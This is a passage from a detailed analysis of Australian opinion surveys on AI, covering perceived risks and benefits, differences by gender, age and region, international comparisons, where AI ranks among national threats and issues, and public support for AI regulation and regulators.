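The figure is lower still when people compare AI with other dangers. In August 2025 YouGov asked people in nine Western countries, including Australia, to pick the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports that only 9–16% in each country put AI or robots in their top three, while 53–65% chose nuclear war. SARA respondents had judged AI the third most likely cause. Both results can be true, because a cause can rank third overall even if most people leave it out of their own top three. But YouGov's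 figure suggests that AI's third place in SARA should not be taken to mean that the fear is common.

### Why one survey found 64% and another 46%

Most of the difference between the March and January surveys comes from people without a firm view. The Safe AI Campaign reports that 46% thought the risks were greater, 33% thought the benefits were greater and 21% were unsure. Leaving out the unsure gives:

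46% ÷ (46% + 33%) = 58%

The campaign's summary says "most" Australians think the risks outweigh the benefits, but people with that view are a majority only among the 79% who took a side.

| Survey | Risks greater | Benefits greater | Neither answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowy Institute, March 2026 | 64% | 34% | 2% |
| Safe AI Campaign, January 2026 | 46% | 33% | 21% |
| The same, without the unsure | 58% | 42% | — |
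| YouGov, August 2025, range for four English-speaking countries | 31–36% | 25–28% | At least 36% |

Making unsure respondents choose can't easily explain the whole gap between the January and March results. For it to do so, 18 percentage points of respondents would have had to move from "unsure" to "risks" and only one point to "benefits". Undecided people may lean towards caution, but probably not that strongly.

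The samples may explain some of the rest, if Talbot Mills's online respondents were more comfortable with technology than the Lowy Institute's panel. The institute also asked about "potential" risks and told people that AI was spreading, which may have made them more wary.

The share of respondents who think the benefits of AI outweigh the risks is almost the same in both surveys, at about a third, which makes it the safest figure to quote. The other two-thirds include people who are convinced AI is dangerous and people who would rather not say, and the split between them depends heavily on whether the pollster lets respondents stay undecided.

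### Women, older people and the regions

Women were more negative about AI than men in each of these surveys, and people outside the cities were more negative in both Roy Morgan polls.

| Group | More problems, 2023 (Roy Morgan) | More problems, 2025 (Roy Morgan) | Risks greater, January 2026 (Safe AI Campaign) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62% | 69% | 49% |
| Men | 52% | 61% | 43% |
| Youngest adults | 51% (under 35) | — | 45% (under 30) |
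| Oldest adults | 64% (65 and over) | 68% (65 and over) | 54% (60 and over) |
| Regional areas | 61% | 69% | — |
| Cities | 56% | 63% | — |

In the January survey, 27% of women and 40% of men thought the benefits of AI were greater than the risks. More women than men were unsure, so the share of all respondents who chose the risks understates the difference between them. Among people who took a side, 64% of women and 52% of men thought the risks were greater.

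The surveys differ more on age. In January 2026, 54% of people aged 60 and over chose risks and 19% chose benefits, while among those aged 30 to 44, 39% chose risks and 43% chose benefits. Roy Morgan found a gap of only six points between its most and least critical age groups in 2025. The gap had been wider in 2023, when 51% of people under 35 thought AI created more problems. In 2025 the least critical group was people aged 35 to 49, at 62%, so the share among under-35s must have risen by at least 11 points in two years. The share among those aged 65 and over changed by four points.

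The Lowy Institute's results also suggest that young people no longer lean in AI's favour. In 2024, Neelam reported that 55% of people aged 18 to 29 thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 36% of those aged 60 and over. Lyons-Jones writes that the 2026 trend "holds uniformly" across age, education and income. This could mean that more people in every group saw greater risks than greater benefits, or that every group moved by a similar amount. In the second case, a fall of 11 points, the national average, would have left 44% of young people seeing greater benefits in March 2026.

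The age pattern almost reverses for extinction. In 2025, Roy Morgan found that 32% of people aged 25 to 34 saw a risk of human extinction from AI within two decades, compared with 21% of those aged 65 and over. Men and women hardly differed. Disliking AI and fearing extinction from it are evidently separate attitudes, held by partly different people.

Results for small groups are much less reliable. In Tasmania, the share who saw an extinction risk fell from 37% in 2023 to 15% in 2025, while the national figure rose. About 2% of Australians live in Tasmania, so the first poll probably included around 30 Tasmanians and the second around 70. The margin of error for a change between two groups that small is about 19 points, even before weighting. When several states are compared, a 22-point fall in one of them isn't surprising.

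The January survey has a different problem with places. The Safe AI Campaign reports that people "in cities" saw greater benefits by 49% to 38%. About two-thirds of Australians live in the state and territory capitals. If 49% of all those people had chosen the benefits, they alone would have supplied the entire national figure of 33%:

67% × 49% = 33%

That would mean almost nobody in the rest of the country chose the benefits, which isn't believable. "Cities" must mean something narrower, perhaps people who live near a city centre, so the figure can't be compared with Roy Morgan's.

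Evidence on education is thin. The Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 25 countries and found that people with less education were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited about AI, as were women, older adults and people who used the internet less often. In rich countries, it counted everyone who stopped at secondary school as less educated. Lyons-Jones's remark about uniformity suggests that education mattered less in Australia, though it may describe only the direction of change.

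### Australia among other countries

The Pew Research Center asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In its 2025 survey of 25 countries, about half of Australians were more concerned than excited, as were about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Brazil and Greece. The Research Agency gives the Australian figure as 49%, compared with 39% in the United Kingdom and 28% in Japan. The median across the 25 countries was 34%.

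Pew repeated the question in 2026 and added countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports results from 37 countries. Xinhua reported that Australians were again among the most likely to be more concerned than excited. The median share who felt this way was 37%, three points higher than in the earlier survey, but this doesn't prove that concern rose by that much worldwide, because the list of countries had changed.

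Australia stands out most on jobs. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reports that 76% of Australians expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in their country over the next 20 years. South Korea matched that figure, followed by the United States at 71%, and the median was 46%. Many people in poorer countries were unsure rather than optimistic, which explains part of Australia's lead.

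The 76% figure also depends on the question's wording. In August 2025, YouGov found that 66% of Australians expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, tied with Britain for the highest share among nine countries. The Safe AI Campaign found that 54% expected this, while another 29% expected AI to create as many jobs as it eliminates. All three surveys found a majority, and both international comparisons put Australia at or near the top.

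People can expect AI to cost jobs without being worried about it overall. South Koreans were as pessimistic as Australians about jobs in 2026, but in Pew's 2025 survey only 16% of them were more concerned than excited about AI, the lowest share of any country surveyed. They may think the benefits of AI outweigh the lost jobs, or expect new technology to help a country with a shrinking workforce.

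In long-running surveys elsewhere, attitudes shifted suddenly between 2022 and 2023 and have changed little since. In the United States, Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Ipsos (2026), which surveyed 32 countries, also found a sudden shift between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the arrival of ChatGPT, and little change afterwards. The Australian increases came later, at least on the questions that the Lowy Institute and Roy Morgan asked. Australians may have reacted later than other people, or those questions may measure something that Pew's and Ipsos's do not.

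Ipsos measures nervousness and excitement separately. On average across its 32 countries, people under 35 were the most likely to be nervous (52%) and the most likely to be excited (56%). Pew asks people to weigh one feeling against the other, so its question can't show that someone feels both strongly.

National averages also do not show how much people within a country disagree. In *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) analysed 2024 surveys from 29 countries on jobs, driverless cars and robotic surgery. Differences between countries accounted for only 5–7% of the variation in attitudes.

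This is compatible with Australia's high ranking. Imagine two countries of equal size, where 76% of people in one and 46% in the other expect fewer jobs. The average is 61%, and each country is 15 points away from it. The share of all variation that lies between the countries is:

0.15² ÷ (0.61 × 0.39) = 0.095, or about 9%

Even when two countries' results differ by 30 points, more than 90% of the variation in answers is within each country rather than between them. Knowing that someone is Australian is therefore a poor guide to what they think about AI, even though national averages can differ widely.

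### Possible reasons for Australia's concern

Wealth is the explanation with the broadest support. Pew found concern especially widespread in high-income countries, and TechSpot suggests this is because people there expect AI to take mostly white-collar jobs. The link is well documented, but the reason for it is still a guess. Wealth also can't explain why Australians are more concerned than people in Japan or the United Kingdom, which are rich too.

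Language may account for some of the difference between countries. YouGov found people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States consistently more negative about AI than people in five Western European countries. People in the English-speaking countries might share the same news stories, films and online arguments, though YouGov didn't test this. Nine countries are also a small sample, and the pattern changes with the question. Pew found Italians among the most concerned and the British much less concerned than Australians.

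Unfamiliarity with AI is a common explanation, and the Australian data seem to support it. In the Safe AI Campaign survey, 58% of people used AI tools, and users saw greater benefits by 49% to 34%. The national figures imply that about 63% of non-users thought the risks were greater:

(46% − 58% × 34%) ÷ 42% = 63%

By the same calculation, the figure for the benefits is only 11% among non-users. The Australian National University's *Almost half of Australian adults have used Generative AI* (2026) also found that most users reported improvements in how they work or study.

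But people who distrust AI are less likely to try it, so these figures can't show that using AI reassures anyone. By contrast, people in the Pew survey who had heard a lot about AI were more worried about its effect on jobs, according to TechSpot. None of these surveys included an experiment that could settle the matter, such as giving a random half of non-users free access and training, then asking both halves the same questions some months later.

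Fear for one's own job doesn't explain much either. Only 26% of Australian workers in the January survey thought AI put their job at risk, about a third of the share in Pew's survey who expected fewer jobs nationally. Workers aged 60 and over were the least likely to feel at risk (13%), yet people of that age were the most likely to expect AI to replace more jobs than it creates (67%). Australians seem to worry mainly about what AI will do to other people's work, and many may be thinking of their children.

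The general pessimism in the Lowy Institute's results may still explain the recent rise in concern. The institute could test this without a new survey if enough members of its standing panel answered in both 2024 and 2026. If the people who became pessimistic about the economy were also the ones who turned against AI, the two changes would probably have a common cause. Even then, pessimism would explain why concern grew, but not why Australia ranks so high. Distrust of the companies and governments in charge of AI might explain the ranking, if Australians are more distrustful than people in comparable countries.

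## Where AI ranks among other national concerns

Australians are more worried about AI than people in most other countries, but they may still care more about other issues, such as rent. A government can pass only a limited number of bills each year, so surveys that compare AI with other concerns are more relevant to its priorities than surveys about AI alone.

AI's ranking depends heavily on how pollsters make the comparison. People who rate each threat separately can call all of them serious, but those who have to pick three issues, or name some without seeing a list, leave out most of their worries.

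### Fifteen threats to Australia

The largest set of ratings comes from the ANU's National Security College, which gets most of its funding from the federal government. Medcalf and colleagues surveyed 6,013 adults from the Life in Australia panel in November 2024, 6,049 in July 2025 and 8,162 in February 2026.

In the first two surveys, people rated how serious each of fifteen threats was to Australia over the next ten years. The table counts a rating as "serious" if it was one of the top two points on the five-point scale, which in July 2025 were "moderate threat" and "major threat". The last column shows how many people thought the consequences for Australia would be catastrophic if the threat occurred within five years. Each person answered that question for five randomly chosen threats, so about 2,000 people judged each one.

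| Threat | Serious, November 2024 | Serious, July 2025 | Major, July 2025 | Catastrophic if it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled attacks | 74% | 77% | 40% | 13% |
| Severe economic crisis | 69% | 75% | 30% | 18% |
| Disruption to critical supplies | 69% | 74% | 28% | 14% |
| Deliberate false information | 72% | 73% | 34% | 8% |
| Foreign interference | 68% | 72% | 31% | 12% |
| Climate change | 67% | 67% | 38% | 22% |
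| Military conflict with another country | 57% | 64% | 21% | 18% |
| Animal or plant disease | 58% | 63% | 22% | 21% |
| Global pandemic | 56% | 61% | 19% | 14% |
| Terrorist attack | 55% | 59% | 20% | 15% |
| Unprecedented natural disasters | 57% | 59% | 24% | 23% |
| Violent unrest | 52% | 57% | 20% | 7% |
| Attack on critical infrastructure | 51% | 56% | 17% | 19% |
| Crime wave | 48% | 54% | 20% | 8% |
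| Foreign military attack | 34% | 42% | 13% | 36% |

AI-enabled attacks ranked first both times. Startup Daily's *Around 3 in every four Australians see AI has a threat* (2025) shows that they also lead when only "major" ratings are counted, with 40% against 38% for climate change. Economic crisis, second on the combined measure, is fifth on this one. AI's lead is only two points on either measure, close to the margin of error, so it is safer to say that AI shared first place.

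The full item, "use of artificial intelligence to attack Australian people or businesses", describes people using AI as a weapon, not AI systems escaping human control. Startup Daily's headline leaves out the attacker and makes AI itself the threat. The survey had no item on loss of control, so some respondents who feared it may have rated this one highly instead.

The first two surveys also had no separate item for cyberattacks, so people who feared ordinary hackers could express this only through the AI item or the one on critical infrastructure. In February 2026 the researchers replaced the AI item with "a major cyberattack targeting Australian people or businesses", and 78% rated it serious. This is so close to the result for the AI item that much of the concern about AI-enabled attacks may be concern about cybercrime.

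Eight focus groups in November 2025 support that reading. Participants talked about cloned voices, fake celebrity endorsements and stolen data, which are serious harms but far less severe than human extinction. They tended to treat AI and cyber threats as one subject. A nurse from Queensland said her husband had lost about $60,000 to an AI scam on Facebook.

Only 13% thought the consequences of AI-enabled attacks would be catastrophic, which ranks AI eleventh of the fifteen threats. The researchers didn't define "catastrophic", and several threats are within a point or two of AI, so its exact rank means little. Far more people (36%) said the same of a foreign military attack, which ranked last for overall seriousness and was considered the least likely threat, though 45% still thought it at least "likely" within five years. AI's high rating seems to reflect how likely people think attacks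 are more than how much damage they expect.

In July 2025, 89% of respondents thought AI-enabled attacks were at least "likely" within five years, tied with false information for the highest share. That total combines three of the four answer options: "likely", "very likely" and "almost certain". 55% chose "very likely" or "almost certain". The 11% who answered "unlikely" are harder to explain, because criminals were already using AI to impersonate people's relatives.

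People also thought Australia was less prepared for AI-enabled attacks than for any other threat on the list. About two-thirds said the country was only slightly prepared or not prepared at all, and 4% said it was very or fully prepared. This is the college's best evidence that people think the government has work to do on AI, although it doesn't show what they would give up to have that work done.

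The surveys are weak evidence that concern about AI grew. The share rating AI-enabled attacks as serious rose by three points between November 2024 and July 2025, less than the average rise of 4.4 points across all fifteen threats. The researchers also changed the answer scale. In 2024 they labelled only its two ends, so respondents who chose the fourth point did not see it labelled a "moderate threat".

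By February 2026 the ranking of threats depended even more on the measure used. Cyberattacks ranked first on the combined measure, but only 34% called them a major threat, compared with 36% for violent extremism and 38% for a world in which no rules restrain the strongest countries. The survey took place two months after a terrorist attack at Bondi, in Sydney. The share who considered terrorism a serious threat had risen to 72%, from 59% the previous July.

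### Safe communities and national security

In November 2024 the college also asked people to choose one of four aims for Australia over the next five years. Peaceful and safe communities came first with 35%, followed by economic prosperity (26%), democratic rights and freedoms (23%) and strengthening Australia's security (15%). When Medcalf and colleagues added second choices, support for safe communities rose to 64%.

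Choosing one aim meant leaving out the others, so the results rank the aims, but they don't show where AI belongs in that ranking. A voter who wants protection from AI scams might choose safe communities, one who worries about deepfakes in elections might choose democratic rights, and one who hopes AI will raise wages might choose prosperity. The low result for "security" suggests that a minister would find it easier to win support for AI rules as protection against fraud than as national security policy.

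The same survey began with a question about what came to mind when people heard the term "national security". Most gave general answers about safety or threats. The most common specific topics were terrorism (15%), borders (14%), the military (12%) and cyber security (10%). The published chart shows seven themes, the smallest at 7%, and AI isn't one of them.

Terrorism was the first specific threat these respondents thought of, but when they considered each of the fifteen threats a few questions later, they rated AI-enabled attacks the most serious and put terrorism eleventh.

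### The Lowy Institute's threat list

The Lowy Institute asks Australians whether each item on a list is a critical threat to Australia's vital interests over the next ten years, an important but not critical threat, or not an important threat. In 2025, the first year the list included AI, 46% called it a critical threat, compared with 65% for cyberattacks from other countries. AI ranked ninth of the eleven threats in the institute's summary, below climate change, infectious diseases and North Korea's nuclear program, and ahead of conflict in the Middle East and American tariffs.

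At least two differences between the surveys probably help explain why AI ranked first in the National Security College's survey but ninth in Lowy's. Lowy's list had a separate item for cyberattacks, so people worried about hackers could say so without using the AI item. Lowy also asked about AI in general, which many people see as useful, while the National Security College's item specified attacks. The ranking would probably change again if a pollster asked about "AI systems that humans can't control".

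The institute did not include AI in its list of threats in March 2026, so there is no newer figure to compare with the 2025 result. Lyons-Jones reports ratings for thirteen threats, led by cyberattacks (62%), a severe downturn in the global economy (60%), international terrorism (59%) and the rise of authoritarian governments (59%). The same poll included a question on the risks and benefits of AI, but it didn't compare AI with any other threat.

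Lyons-Jones also reports that in May and June 2026 the institute asked whether the government should spend about $20 billion over four years on infrastructure for emergency fuel reserves, and 74% were in favour. A similar question about AI safety, with a realistic cost, would be much more useful to a treasurer than another threat rating. But it would show whether AI safety is a priority only if respondents had to choose between it and other uses of the money.

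### The most important issues facing the country

Each month Ipsos asks about 1,000 adults from an online panel to pick the three most important issues facing Australia from a list of nineteen. In October 2026, 65% picked the cost of living and 38% picked housing (Ipsos, 2026). Petrol prices, crime and the economy each had 26%.

The list of issues includes neither AI nor technology. People worried about AI can only choose a related issue, such as unemployment, crime or defence, which makes their answers indistinguishable from those of people worried about factory closures or burglary. The October survey came soon after news of the AI intrusion into Medicare, but respondents had no way to say that AI had become one of their main concerns.

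The results still show how little room there is for a new issue. If everyone picks three, the shares add up to 300%, and the top five issues had 181% between them in October. Suppose Ipsos added AI and it did as well as the average of the other fourteen issues:

(300% − 181%) ÷ 15 = 8%

AI could do better or worse than that, but to reach the top five it would need roughly three times as much support.

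Other surveys of the full range of public concerns also find economic worries well ahead. In the Scanlon Institute's *Mapping Social Cohesion 2024* (2024), 49% said the most important problem facing Australia was economic and 14% said it was housing. That leaves at most 37% for all other problems, including AI. Cost pressures and housing were also the top two issues in Flinders University's *Australians voice outlook and rising impact of wicked problems* (2026), a survey of what concerns people in their communities.

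The Australian Election Study, a large survey of voters, has been run after every federal election since 1987. The study's *The 2025 Australian federal election* reports that two in three voters named an economic issue as their top concern. The cost of living came first among supporters of all the major parties. Housing came second among renters, with one in five naming it as their top concern, according to the ANU Reporter's *2025 Australian Election Study reveals factors that led to unprecedented Labor win* (2025). No more than a third of voters can have put AI or any other non-economic issue, such as climate change or health, first.

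Some voters who gave an economic answer may have been thinking of AI. A graphic designer who loses clients to an image generator and has trouble paying the mortgage could reasonably tell a pollster that the problem is the cost of living. Lowering electricity prices in response to that answer would not address the designer's concern about AI.

A list can also make an issue look more important than it would if people had to name it themselves. JWS Research, an Australian polling company, asks both ways. In one of its surveys, 58% named the cost of living without prompting as one of their three most important issues, while 80% picked it from a list. People could pick five issues from the list, which explains some of the gap. In November 2025, 54% named the cost of living without prompting, according to JWS Research's *True Issues 39* (2025). The effect of a list may well be larger for AI, since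 few people need to be reminded of the cost of living.

### Naming a danger without a list

Open-ended questions list no answer options, so people can give only answers that occur to them. Researchers have used such questions abroad to find out who thinks of AI as a possible cause of human extinction. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, for example, about 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI.

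In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities ran a larger study, asking 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. An AI model from OpenAI sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked the sorting by hand. They also weighted the results by age, education, past vote and other traits.

They estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% for pandemics and 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events. AI was roughly level with natural disasters, such as storms and earthquakes (10%).

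When YouGov gave British people a list of possible causes in 2023, about 17% chose AI or robots. The real effect of the list was probably larger than those eight points. YouGov let people choose up to three causes and most seem to have chosen two, while nearly everyone in the open-ended study gave three. As a share of all answers, AI went from about 3% to 8.5%:

9% ÷ 3 = 3%

17% ÷ 2 = 8.5%

Rethink Priorities suggests two explanations for why people are more likely to choose AI from a list than to name it in answer to an open-ended question. They may not think of AI until they see it on the list, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, and seeing it on the list reassures them that it is an acceptable answer. If the second explanation is right, open-ended questions understate how many people fear extinction from AI, and more people may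 name it as the idea becomes more respectable.

Whether people name AI also doesn't show how likely they think it is to cause extinction. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was around 1%. Many people evidently give a fairly high probability to a danger they wouldn't have mentioned themselves.

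SARA and YouGov both gave Australians a list of possible causes of extinction instead of asking an open question. The closest open questions put to Australians were about other subjects. Talbot Mills asked people to name the biggest risk from AI, so they were already thinking about AI when they answered. Its one-word question for Minderoo and the unprompted question from JWS were about issues facing the country, so people had to weigh extinction against everyday concerns such as rent.

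When YouGov gave people a list to choose from in 2025, 9–16% in each country, including Australia, chose AI. If Australians resemble the British, and about half as many would name AI without the list, a rough guess for the unprompted Australian share is 5–8%.

### What worry and salience predict about votes

Most people can consider AI a serious threat while almost nobody considers it their main concern, because people consider many threats serious. In the July 2025 survey, the shares of respondents who rated each of the fifteen threats "moderate" or "major" add up to 953%, so the average respondent called nine or ten threats serious. The "major" ratings alone add up to 377%, or nearly four threats per person. If those respondents had then been asked to choose three national issues from a list that also included housing, hospitals and grocery prices, they would have had to leave out most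 of the threats they had just called serious.

Threat ratings are more useful for predicting how people will react to a policy once they hear about it. Three-quarters of people consider AI-enabled attacks serious and very few think the country is well prepared, so a government that strengthens its defences is unlikely to meet much public opposition. Opposition could grow if the policy is expensive or if businesses that expect the rules to hurt them campaign against it.

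Salience is probably the better guide to votes, because a voter has one ballot for dozens of issues. In the 2025 election, voters preferred Labor's policies on nine of the ten issues in the Australian Election Study, according to *Better policies; better leader*, an article about the results. The exception was national security, which wasn't a salient issue in that election, and Labor won comfortably. About three-quarters of respondents rated AI-enabled attacks as serious in each of the National Security College's first two surveys, held six months before the vote and two months after it. That worry may have affected some votes, but it didn't make security an important issue in the campaign.

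The parties would also have to differ on AI before it could decide many votes. A voter who cares strongly about AI safety has no reason to switch if both major parties promise the same regulator, or if neither says anything. An experiment could separate how much voters care about AI from whether the parties differ on it, by asking people to choose between invented candidates whose positions on AI, housing and tax vary at random. If the AI position changed few choices even when the candidates disagreed sharply, politicians could ignore the threat ratings at election time without losing many votes.

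Issues that rank low can rise quickly, however. Concern about petrol prices rose by ten points in a single month in the October 2026 Ipsos survey. Petrol prices hadn't been among the top four issues in Ipsos's March survey, taken just after the strikes on Iran but before the disruption to shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. An AI failure that emptied bank accounts or shut down hospitals could raise AI's ranking in a similar way, provided that pollsters had given people a way to name AI as a concern.

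## Surveys on trust and on which rules people want

Few Australians name AI as one of the country's main problems, but large majorities support almost any AI rule that pollsters describe to them. In August 2025 Talbot Mills Research polled about 2,000 people for the Minderoo Foundation on fifteen measures. Support ranged from 76% for helping smaller companies develop AI to 89% for making companies get consent before using personal information.

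Similar levels of overall support are a poor guide to which rules matter most to people. Making it a crime to build AI tools for creating child sexual abuse material had 85% support, and so did making employers consult and retrain staff who lose work to AI. In Minderoo's focus groups, participants backed the criminal law unanimously but liked the duty on employers least of the four ideas they discussed, partly because it might burden small businesses. In the survey, the two rules differed only in strong support, which was 68% for the criminal law and 54% for the duty on employers.

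### Strict, balanced or minimal rules

Talbot Mills also asked the same respondents to choose between three approaches: strict rules that limit risk "even if it slows innovation", a balanced approach with "clear rules to protect people, but still allow innovation", and minimal rules that "let the market decide". Anyone who chose the balanced approach then had to say which of the other two they leaned towards, "even if only slightly".

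Later in the questionnaire, people answered the three-way question again. In another question, they chose between the opinion that AI is a serious risk that needs heavy regulation and the opinion that it is a natural development with massive benefits that government would only stifle. Talbot Mills repeated the three-way question and the follow-up in January 2026 for the Safe AI Campaign.

| Question | Strict or heavy | Balanced | Minimal | Unsure |
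|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three options, August 2025 | 28% | 61% | 4% | 7% |
| Three options again, after more information | 35% | 57% | 5% | 3% |
| With leanings added, August 2025 | 64% | — | 26% | 11% |
| Two opinions about AI, August 2025 | 59% | — | 31% | 10% |
| Three options, January 2026 | 36% | 53% | 5% | 5% |
| With leanings added, January 2026 | 69% | — | 22% | 9% |

Campaigners for strict rules and industry lobbyists could both truthfully cite the August answers. Of the same respondents, 64% leaned towards strict rules, but 65% chose something milder when strict rules were an option.

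The balanced option was the easiest to like because its description offered both protection and innovation and mentioned no drawback, while the description of the strict option included a warning about innovation. Most of Minderoo's focus-group participants preferred a balanced approach but had little idea what it would involve.

The 69% who favour strict rules consists of 36% who chose them outright and 33% who chose a balanced option and then leaned towards strictness, perhaps only slightly. *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first*, an article by Calabrese for Minderoo, which commissioned the survey, describes the 69% as the share who favour strict rules when "the balanced option is removed". However, everyone saw the balanced option first, and 53% chose it. A new sample shown only two options might answer differently.

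Support for minimal rules depends even more on the question format. Only 4% chose them in August, but 45% of the same respondents agreed that it is better to allow innovation and deal with AI problems as they arise, which is close to what the minimal option offered. So at least 41% of the sample agreed with that statement but did not choose minimal rules.

A majority of people who use AI favour strict rules on some measures but not others. In August, 74% of them chose the balanced approach. When Talbot Mills included leanings, they favoured strict over minimal rules by 53% to 38%, but they split 45% to 46% on the two opinions about AI.

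Outright support for strict rules rose from 28% to 36%, well outside the margin of error of 2.9 points. However, support also rose by seven points within the August survey, between the first and second time people answered the question. A few minutes of thinking about AI had almost the same effect as the five months between surveys. The January questionnaire covered seventeen possible harms, compared with fourteen in August, so if those questions came before the one about strict rules, they could account for part of the increase.

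### Few people have heard of the government's plans

In a January 2026 Talbot Mills survey, only 9% of respondents said they had heard of the AI Safety Institute or the National AI Plan, the AI strategy the government had released the previous month. When asked about government announcements on AI without either being named, 4% (86 people) remembered one, and 37% of those couldn't say what it was. Awareness of the institute or the plan was 17% among people under 30 and 2% among those aged 60 and over, who are also the most in favour of strict rules.

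Most people didn't know about the government's plans, so the demand for stricter rules is not a judgement on those plans. A voter might ask for a public body that assesses AI without realising that Australia has one.

After reading a sentence about each initiative, 57% of respondents thought the institute would be effective and 54% thought the plan would be. Only 12% chose "very effective" for the institute and 10% for the plan. The descriptions repeated the government's aims, such as keeping people safe and sharing the benefits of AI widely, so the answers mostly measure whether those aims sound sensible. They can't show whether people would be satisfied with either initiative's budget or legal powers.

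### Would strong rules make people use AI more?

The Tech Policy Design Institute argues that regulation would increase the use of AI. Lagonsin reports that 85% of the 2,300 people the think tank surveyed backed government regulation, and 70% said they would use AI more if there were strong rules. Only 1% trusted AI completely, and 44% had little or no trust that it would be used responsibly.

The Tech Policy Design Institute divides Australians into four groups, according to the notes for its podcast episode *Earning trust* (2026). The largest, at 45%, is "regulation-enabled adopters", who are open to AI but waiting for clear safeguards. Another 28% are "tech champions", who think regulation helps the economy, 15% are "entrenched sceptics", who put protection first, and 12% are "self-assured adopters", who prefer to make their own way. The label "regulation-enabled adopters" assumes that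 regulation would enable these people to adopt AI, which the institute would need to prove.

A stated intention is weak evidence of what someone will do. Respondents could say yes without committing to anything, and they could imagine whatever rules they liked, including ones that no parliament would pass. Many would probably have used AI more even without those rules.

The ANU and Google survey gives an idea of how many. In October 2025 Herrington, Biddle and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in Australia*, asked 3,577 people about their plans for the next 12 months without mentioning new rules. About 60% of those who had used generative AI expected to use it more, and 35.5% of those who hadn't expected to start. Since 48.6% of the sample had used it, the share planning to start or do more was:

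(48.6% × 59.9%) + (51.4% × 35.5%) = 47%

If the institute's respondents had similar plans, up to two-thirds of its 70% could be people who would have used AI more under the existing rules. The institute could check this by asking a random half of its sample about a future with strong rules and the other half about a future with the existing rules. The difference between the halves would be a better estimate of how people think regulation would change their use of AI.

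People who say they are waiting for safeguards may not be waiting at all. The research company Verian, in Verian's *Understanding Australians' reactions to Artificial Intelligence*, reports that three-quarters of Australians used an AI tool in the past year. If 45% are waiting for safeguards, at least a fifth of the population must be both waiting and using AI:

75% + 45% − 100% = 20%

The best evidence on actual behaviour comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a global University of Melbourne study funded by the university and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm. It compared surveys in 17 countries from late 2022 and from about two years later. The share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, and Australia had one of the largest increases. Over the same period, trust in AI fell in most of the countries,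 and people overall were no more likely to think their laws were adequate. Workers evidently didn't need better rules or more trust to start using AI, though some may have felt pressure from their employers.

The same study also gives some support to the institute's argument. In its statistical model, the strongest influence on trust was whether people thought the safeguards were adequate and had confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI. But the direction of cause is uncertain, because people who are trusting by nature will tend to think well of AI, companies and the law.

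### Australia among 47 countries

Gillespie and her team surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. They used online research panels and matched each sample to the country's population by age, gender and region. In their summary of the Australian results, they report that Australians were less likely than people in any other country surveyed to think that AI's benefits outweigh its risks.

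| View | Australia | All 47 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI | 36% | 46% |
| Accept the use of AI in society | 49% | 72% |
| Benefits outweigh risks | 30% | 42% |
| Regulation is necessary | 77% | 70% |
| Current laws and safeguards are adequate | 30% | 43% |

The averages include 17 emerging economies, such as India and Nigeria, where people are much more positive about AI. In the advanced economies alone, 39% of people trust AI. Australia is three points lower, which is about the margin of error for a sample of 1,000. But 65% of people in advanced economies accept the use of AI, 16 points more than in Australia.

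The result on current law is less informative than it looks. About 90% of Australians didn't know of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country. Even so, 30% called the existing protections adequate, so at least 20% approved of protections they couldn't identify:

30% + 90% − 100% = 20%

Many of those who called the protections inadequate must have been guessing too. Australia's privacy and consumer laws already cover some uses of AI, but people who don't know this can't judge how well those laws work. The low score is good evidence that people don't feel protected, but it does little to show where the law has gaps.

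### Government, existing regulators or a new body

Australians mostly expect the government to deal with AI's risks, though fewer agree on a new regulator. Talbot Mills Research's *Consolidated findings* (2026) reports that when people were asked who should be most responsible for managing the risks, 38% chose government in January 2026, down from 42% in August, and 27% chose technology companies. Participants in its 2026 focus groups often chose government reluctantly. One woman in Perth thought it might be too slow to keep up but was probably the only body that could do the job.

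Respondents to the ANU and Google survey could assign responsibility to several parties. About 66% agreed that governing the use of generative AI is the government's responsibility, 61% that organisations should govern their own use, and 59% that individual users should. An independent authority had the least support, at 48%, and another 35% neither agreed nor disagreed.

The Queensland researchers found 86% support for a new regulator in 2024, and Talbot Mills found 79% support for an independent oversight body in August 2025. Those questions presented a new body as an addition, so people could support it without taking responsibility away from anyone else. "Independent authority" may also have sounded vaguer than a body modelled on the medicines regulator. Between half and nearly nine-tenths of Australians favour a specialist regulator, depending on how pollsters ask the question.

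The Tech Policy Design Institute found that 49% preferred rules for particular sectors, such as healthcare and policing, either alone or combined with a general AI Act. At the launch of the research in May 2026, Charlton welcomed its message that safety and adoption go together. He said the government had decided against a central AI authority because it would duplicate the work of existing regulators. The 49% figure only partly supports his position, because it includes people who want an AI Act as well as sector rules.

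Trust in the government to handle AI also differs by party. In the ANU and Google survey, 56% of respondents trusted the Australian government at least somewhat to develop or manage generative AI responsibly. The share was 74% among voters for Labor, the governing party, and 45% among Liberal voters. If the Liberals won office, these figures might well reverse, even if the AI rules stayed the same.

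### Whether the sponsor changes the result

Organisations with different interests paid for these surveys. Minderoo campaigns for AI safety rules, KPMG advises companies on technology, and Google sells AI. If sponsors could influence the answers, the surveys' results should differ even on similar questions.

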